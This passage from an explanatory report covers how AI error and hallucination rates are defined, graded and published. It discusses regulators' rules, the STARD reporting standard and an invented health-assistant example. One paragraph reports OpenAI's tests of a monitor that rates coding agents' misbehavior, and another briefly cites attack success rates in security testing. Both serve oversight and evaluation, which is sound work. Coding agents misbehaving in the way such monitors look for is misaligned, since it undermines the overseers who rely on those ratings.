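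The guidance also warns against *discrepant resolution*, in which researchers recheck only the cases where two tests disagree. Suppose a grader and a doctor agree on 900 of 1,000 claims. A second doctor rechecks the other 100 and sides with the grader on 60 of them, and the developer announces 96% agreement. This rechecking can only raise the figure, because nobody rechecks the 900 claims on which the grader and the first doctor may both have been wrong.

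The FDA has mostly described the problem of evaluating generative AI. In November 2024 it asked an advisory committee how to evaluate devices with open-ended output, and it listed hallucinations among the risks in its briefing paper. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it asked manufacturers for representative test data, confidence intervals and results by patient group, but did not set a unit for errors in generated text. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on decision-support software, widening the range of tools for doctors that it does not intend to regulate as devices.

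The US standards institute, NIST, publishes voluntary advice. In its 2024 profile on generative AI, it uses the word "confabulation" for confidently stated false content and advises developers not to extrapolate a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. In January 2026 it released a draft on running automated benchmarks of language models and reporting the results.

A NIST report published the following month distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A tester who asks a model the same 200 questions many times can measure the error rate on those questions very precisely. But if that rate is 5%, the margin of error for the wider set is still about 3 percentage points, because the tester has tried only 200 questions from it.

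### Who makes the four choices

The rules differ most in how much they leave to the developer:

| Rule | Error definition | Denominator | Prompt mix | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas settlement | company chooses and discloses | company chooses and discloses | company chooses; disclosed as part of the method | company chooses; disclosed as part of the method |
| FTC order | company chooses | company chooses and records why | must suit expected uses, with reasons on file | qualified people using accepted methods |
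| EU AI Act | provider chooses | provider chooses and declares the metric | must represent the intended purpose | provider chooses |
| FDA guidance on diagnostic tests | wrong result against the reference standard | patients with the condition, and patients without it | patients like those who will take the test | best available reference standard |
| NIST advice | developer chooses | developer chooses | advice against narrow tests | developer chooses |

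The Texas entries for prompt mix and grader are based on the assumption that a company can't explain its method without describing both. The FDA can give such specific advice partly because a diagnostic test usually gives one result per patient, and a doctor can check that result by other means. A language model's response may contain 20 claims of very different importance, so a regulator who wanted equally specific rules would first have to decide whether to count claims, responses or tasks.

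## Which rates to publish, and for whom

The error rate worth publishing depends on what the reader has to decide. A user reading a model's answer has to decide whether to rely on it, while a regulator has to decide whether a whole type of use needs attention.

| Reader | Decision | Rate | What has to accompany it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reading an answer | rely on it or check it | share of answers with a serious error | the kind of question it applies to |
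| Developer | keep or drop a change to the model | claim-level error rate | claims per response |
| Buyer | use the model for a job or not | task-level error rate after normal checking | time spent on checking |
| Regulator | where to step in | error rates by domain | volume of use in each domain |

The person reading an answer can ignore abstentions, because the model has already answered. Most minor errors don't matter much to that reader either. Someone asking about a rash won't be harmed if the answer gives the wrong year for a medical study.

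A developer comparing two versions of a model wants to know whether a change made its statements more accurate. The claim-level error rate measures this most directly. The number of claims per response shows whether answers also got longer, in which case users may see as many errors per answer as before, even though a smaller share of claims is wrong.

A buyer cares about errors in the finished work, which depend on the staff who check it as well as the model. Suppose 4% of one model's drafts contain a serious error, but staff catch 80% of these errors because they are obvious. Another model makes serious errors in only 3% of drafts, but they are plausible and staff catch 40%. After checking, 0.8% of the first model's drafts still contain a serious error, compared with 1.8% of the second's.

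Public benchmarks don't measure the errors that remain after a lawyer corrects an AI model's work. Artificial Analysis tests AI agents on 120 private legal tasks from the company Harvey, and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. That is close to the right unit for a law firm, but the test scores the agents' work without a lawyer's corrections, so the firm would still need a trial with its own staff.

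A regulator needs a separate rate for each domain, based on enough questions to be reliable. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, GPT-5 with a keyword retriever made no hallucinated claims on five civil-code questions that contained a false premise. Five answers without hallucinations are compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. On a larger set of false-premise questions, written by a legal expert, the same system hallucinated in 32% of its answers.

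### One score, two rates, a floor or an estimate

People who favor a single net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, argue that a buyer usually wants one model and that most people will remember one number. They add that a developer with one published target can't advertise whichever rate happened to improve. A single score can also be stable. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, the scores of 86 models on its public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so developers don't seem to have gained much from seeing the public questions.

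A net score hides trade-offs in a single number, and its penalty for wrong answers won't suit every user. Defenders can reply that anyone choosing a model has to make these trade-offs somehow, and that a stated penalty makes them openly. This is a good reason to publish a net score, but only alongside the counts behind it. The score also suits only questions with one answer, because a response with seven true claims and one false one can't be counted as simply correct or wrong.

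Supporters of publishing both claim-level and response-level rates argue that readers can't calculate one from the other. Their best example is GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI reported a 23% improvement per claim but only 3% per response.

Publishing more numbers makes selective quotation easier, which is the usual objection to it. A company could put the 23% in an advertisement and leave out the 3%. But a company that publishes fewer numbers can still choose the flattering rate before publication, when outsiders can't see what it left out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of selection in AI testing, including publishing results only for models with safeguards switched on and comparing a new model with competitors' outdated scores. A better remedy than publishing fewer numbers is to name the headline rate before the test and publish the full table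 whatever the result.

A *consistency floor* credits a model only if it is right on every repeat. Its supporters are thinking of people who use a model many times. For them, an average over single tries is too optimistic, as Humanity's First Exam showed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) likewise presents research on the reliability of AI agents as directly relevant to the US standards institute's advice on benchmarks.

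A floor depends on how many times each question is repeated. With enough repeats, almost any model will fail at least once, and each repeat costs money. OpenAI already handles this sensibly in its security tests by reporting how often attackers succeed against GPT-6 Astra at least once in 1, 10 and 15 attempts. A factual test could report the share of questions that get at least one wrong answer in 1, 5 and 20 tries, along with the share of abstentions.

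The last proposal is to estimate error rates in actual use, because harm happens in real conversations and a rate from any other set of prompts is at best a substitute. But usage data are private. A developer can't publish people's medical questions, for example, so outsiders can't check the rate.

A regulator doesn't need the conversations, only the share of use in each domain and the error rate there. The developer can also let someone independent inspect the data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for details that could help someone build a weapon. The developer gives the details to a third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that party. The same arrangement would work for private conversations. It would show that the developer had done the calculation honestly, but it wouldn't remove the biases that OpenAI has found in its own estimates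 from past traffic.

Any rate that counts only serious errors depends on severity ratings, which is a problem because two doctors may disagree about whether a mistake is serious. But leaving severity out is also a judgment, because a net score that subtracts one point for every wrong answer treats all errors as equally serious, and hardly anyone believes they are.

Raters mostly disagree about cases near the threshold, as OpenAI found when it tested an automated monitor that rates coding agents' misbehavior from 0 to 4. On 21 transcripts that OpenAI had labeled as level 3, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or more 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so only 69% of the time but gave at least a 2 in 98.2% of cases. The monitor rarely missed the problem, and its ratings varied mainly in severity. These transcripts concern misbehavior rather than false statements, but the same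 remedy should work for both. Evaluators can define "serious" by its consequences before the test, have two people rate each error independently, and publish the count under a stricter and a looser threshold.

A developer can adopt more than one of these proposals. The counts behind the paired rates take up little space, and for short questions readers can also use them to calculate a net score. A consistency floor requires repeating the test, and an estimate for actual use requires knowing the mix of prompts. If there is room for only one number, such as on a product page, the best choice is how many of every 1,000 answers in actual use contain a serious error, because it is the only one of these figures that an ordinary user can act on without knowing how the test worked.

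### STARD and what it achieved

Medicine has had a standard for reporting test accuracy since 2003, which is long enough to see whether it worked. STARD, short for Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist for researchers who publish a study of a medical test. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, expanded it from 25 items to 30. It sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the choice of measure to the researchers, but they must describe:

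- the intended use of the test, such as screening or diagnosis;
- where, when and how they found their patients, and whether they took them consecutively, at random or for convenience;
- the test and the reference standard, in enough detail for others to repeat them;
- whether the people judging one result knew the other;
- how they handled unclear and missing results;
- how severe the disease was in the patients who had it;
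- the two-by-two table, and accuracy estimates with confidence intervals;
- the study's registration, protocol and funding.

Bossuyt and colleagues added registration partly to prevent selective reporting, because a researcher who registers a study in advance can't quietly drop it if the results disappoint.

Reporting has improved slightly since STARD appeared. Korevaar and Cohen (2015), in *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a pooled analysis of six before-and-after comparisons, which found that studies reported 1.4 more of STARD's 25 items. In twelve leading journals, the average rose from 11.9 items in 2000 to 13.6 in 2004 and 15.3 in 2012. Korevaar and Cohen, who both helped write the 2015 version, had expected more because all but one of those journals endorsed STARD. The average rose as much in the four years around the launch as in the next eight, so some of the improvement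 may have had other causes.

*Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* gives somewhat better evidence that STARD itself improved reporting. After adjustment for the journals' impact factors, adherence to the checklist was flat before 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. But only the MRI and CT studies improved, while adherence in SPECT studies stayed at about 72%. A journal's impact factor also predicted good reporting better than whether its instructions to authors mentioned STARD.

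Requiring the STARD checklist may work better than recommending it. *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow it in 2017. The journal's studies reported an average of 15.1 of the 29 items in 2015 and 16.3 in 2019, according to Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*. *Radiology* made the checklist compulsory in 2016, and its average rose by 2.2 items over the same years, according to Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*. The two gains differ by only one item, and other differences between the journals could explain that.

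Even with a compulsory checklist, few *Radiology* studies included the item that would help readers most, the two-by-two table behind their accuracy figures. In 2019, only 3 of 27 studies included it, and only 6 explained how they had handled unclear results. By contrast, the share of studies with a diagram of how patients moved through the study rose from 38% to 96%.

### Which items carry over to AI

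Most of STARD applies to AI error rates with little change. The table compares STARD with STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' proposed standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed STREAM with 23 experts and say many of its points also apply to other subjects.

| STARD item | Equivalent for an AI error rate | STREAM's summary checklist |
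|---|---|---|
| Intended use | who will use the model, and for what | the threat that the test is relevant to |
| How researchers found patients | where the prompts came from and how the tester sampled them | no equivalent |
| The test, in repeatable detail | model version, tools, instructions and reasoning effort | exact version, safeguards and prompting methods |
| Reference standard and blinding | the grader, and whether it could see which model wrote the answer | the grader, and any comparison with people or other graders |
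| Unclear and missing results | claims marked "unsure", and abstentions | no equivalent |
| Severity of disease | how many errors are serious | no equivalent |
| Two-by-two table | the grader's verdicts against a person's | no equivalent |
| Confidence intervals | intervals that allow for clustering | uncertainty, and number of test runs |
| Registration and protocol | headline rate chosen before the test | what would disprove the conclusions, and whether the developer registered it in advance |

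STREAM's gaps make sense for its purpose. Testers of dangerous abilities want to know whether a model *can* do something, so they look for its best performance, and it matters little whether the prompts are typical. An error rate measures how *often* something happens, and it depends heavily on how the tester chose the prompts and counted the unclear cases. STREAM also includes a useful item that STARD lacks, a sample question with the model's response. One example each of a "serious" and a "minor" error would explain a developer's severity ratings better than a paragraph of definitions.

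Other proposals are broader but leave more to the tester. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge." NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document, covers similar ground but excludes the interpretation of results and tests of agents. Buyers most need those parts, because a task-level rate often comes from an agent and they have to base a decision on it. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers principles for all evaluators, including developers, government agencies and independent researchers, whose disclosure habits differ.

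*EvalCards* (2025) compares the present situation with chemistry before the Karlsruhe Congress of 1860. Chemists then used different atomic weights, so they could write different formulas for the same compound. AI error rates have a similar problem. Existing law mostly leaves the choice of unit to the developer.

The experience at *Radiology* suggests that the priority for AI should be a short standard whose central item is a table of counts, and an editor, buyer or regulator who sends back any submission without that table. A long checklist is probably the wrong approach. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adapts STARD for AI systems that diagnose disease. A later review, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, lists the guideline's length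 as a possible barrier to using it.

### A full report for an invented health assistant

Suppose a company tests a health assistant on 1,100 questions, each from a different user's conversation. The assistant abstains on 100 and answers 1,000, with 8 claims in each answer. A language model grades the 8,000 claims and flags 250 as false. Doctors check every flagged claim and confirm that 160 are false. Those 160 claims appear in 90 answers.

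Before the test, the company defined a serious error as one that could lead someone to delay urgent care or take a harmful treatment. Two doctors rate the 90 faulty answers independently. They agree that 14 contain a serious error and disagree about 8 others. A third doctor finds a serious error in 4 of those 8, for a total of 18.

| Rate | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 160 of 8,000 claims | 2% | 1.5% to 2.5% |
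| Answers with any error | 90 of 1,000 answers | 9% | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Answers with a serious error | 18 of 1,000 answers | 1.8% | 1.1% to 2.8% |

As shares of all 1,100 questions, including the 100 abstentions, the last two rates are 8.2% and 1.6%.

The confidence interval for the rate of false claims has to allow for errors clustering within answers. If errors were independent, about 149 answers would contain at least one, but only 90 do. Suppose that 50 of those 90 answers contain one false claim, 24 contain two, 9 contain three and 7 contain five. This pattern implies a correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same answer. The 8,000 claims then give only as much precision as about 3,300 independent ones, which widens the margin of error from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

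The prompt mix changes the headline rate much more. To learn about the riskiest questions, the company deliberately tested more questions about medicines than people usually ask. In the test, 0.4% of answers giving general information contained a serious error, compared with 1.6% of answers about symptoms and 4.8% of answers about medicines. In actual use, these types make up 70%, 20% and 10% of answers. The reweighted rate is

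(0.70 × 0.4%) + (0.20 × 1.6%) + (0.10 × 4.8%) = 1.08%

Finally, the company has to allow for errors that the grader missed. The doctors have already removed the grader's false alarms, so only its sensitivity matters. The company planted one serious error in each of 100 correct answers, and the grader caught 90. Dividing 1.08% by 0.90 gives 1.2%, or 12 answers in 1,000. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, in which case the true rate is higher.

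Users should see a sentence like this:

> About 12 of every 1,000 answers from this assistant contain an error that could harm your health. For answers about medicines, the rate is about 53 in every 1,000, so it's best to check any dose with a pharmacist.

Readers can understand either figure without knowing what a claim or a hallucination is. If the app can recognize a question about medicines, it could show only the second figure, next to the answer.

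The regulator should get the counts as well as the rates:

| | General information | Symptoms | Medicines | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 520 | 280 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Abstentions | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Answers tested | 500 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Claims tested | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| False claims | 28 | 32 | 100 | 160 |
| Answers with any error | 20 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
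| Answers with a serious error | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Serious, per 1,000 answers, corrected for misses | 4 | 18 | 53 | 12 |
| 95% interval | 1 to 16 | 7 to 45 | 31 to 91 | 7 to 20 |
| Answers per month in actual use | 1,400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Expected answers with a serious error per month | 6,200 | 7,100 | 10,700 | 24,000 |

The overall figure of 12 per 1,000 reflects the mix of questions people actually ask, not the mix in the test. Medicines account for 10% of answers but 44% of the expected serious errors, so a regulator should look there first. General information has by far the lowest rate but still produces about 6,200 answers with a serious error a month, because people ask for it so often. That estimate is the least certain, since it is based on only two errors in the test.

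The notes under the table should give the exact model version and settings, the test dates, the grader's 250 flags and how many the doctors confirmed, and the results of the planted-error test. The company should also give the range for severity. In the test, the rate is 14 per 1,000 counting only the answers that both doctors called serious, and 22 per 1,000 counting those that at least one doctor called serious.

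The developer can use the same counts to judge the next version, as long as it keeps the grader, the definition of "serious" and the mix of questions fixed. A clinic that wants nurses to check the assistant's answers before sending them to patients also needs to know what share of the serious errors the nurses would catch, which it can learn only from a trial. If they caught two-thirds, about 4 of every 1,000 messages would still contain a serious error when they reached the patient.
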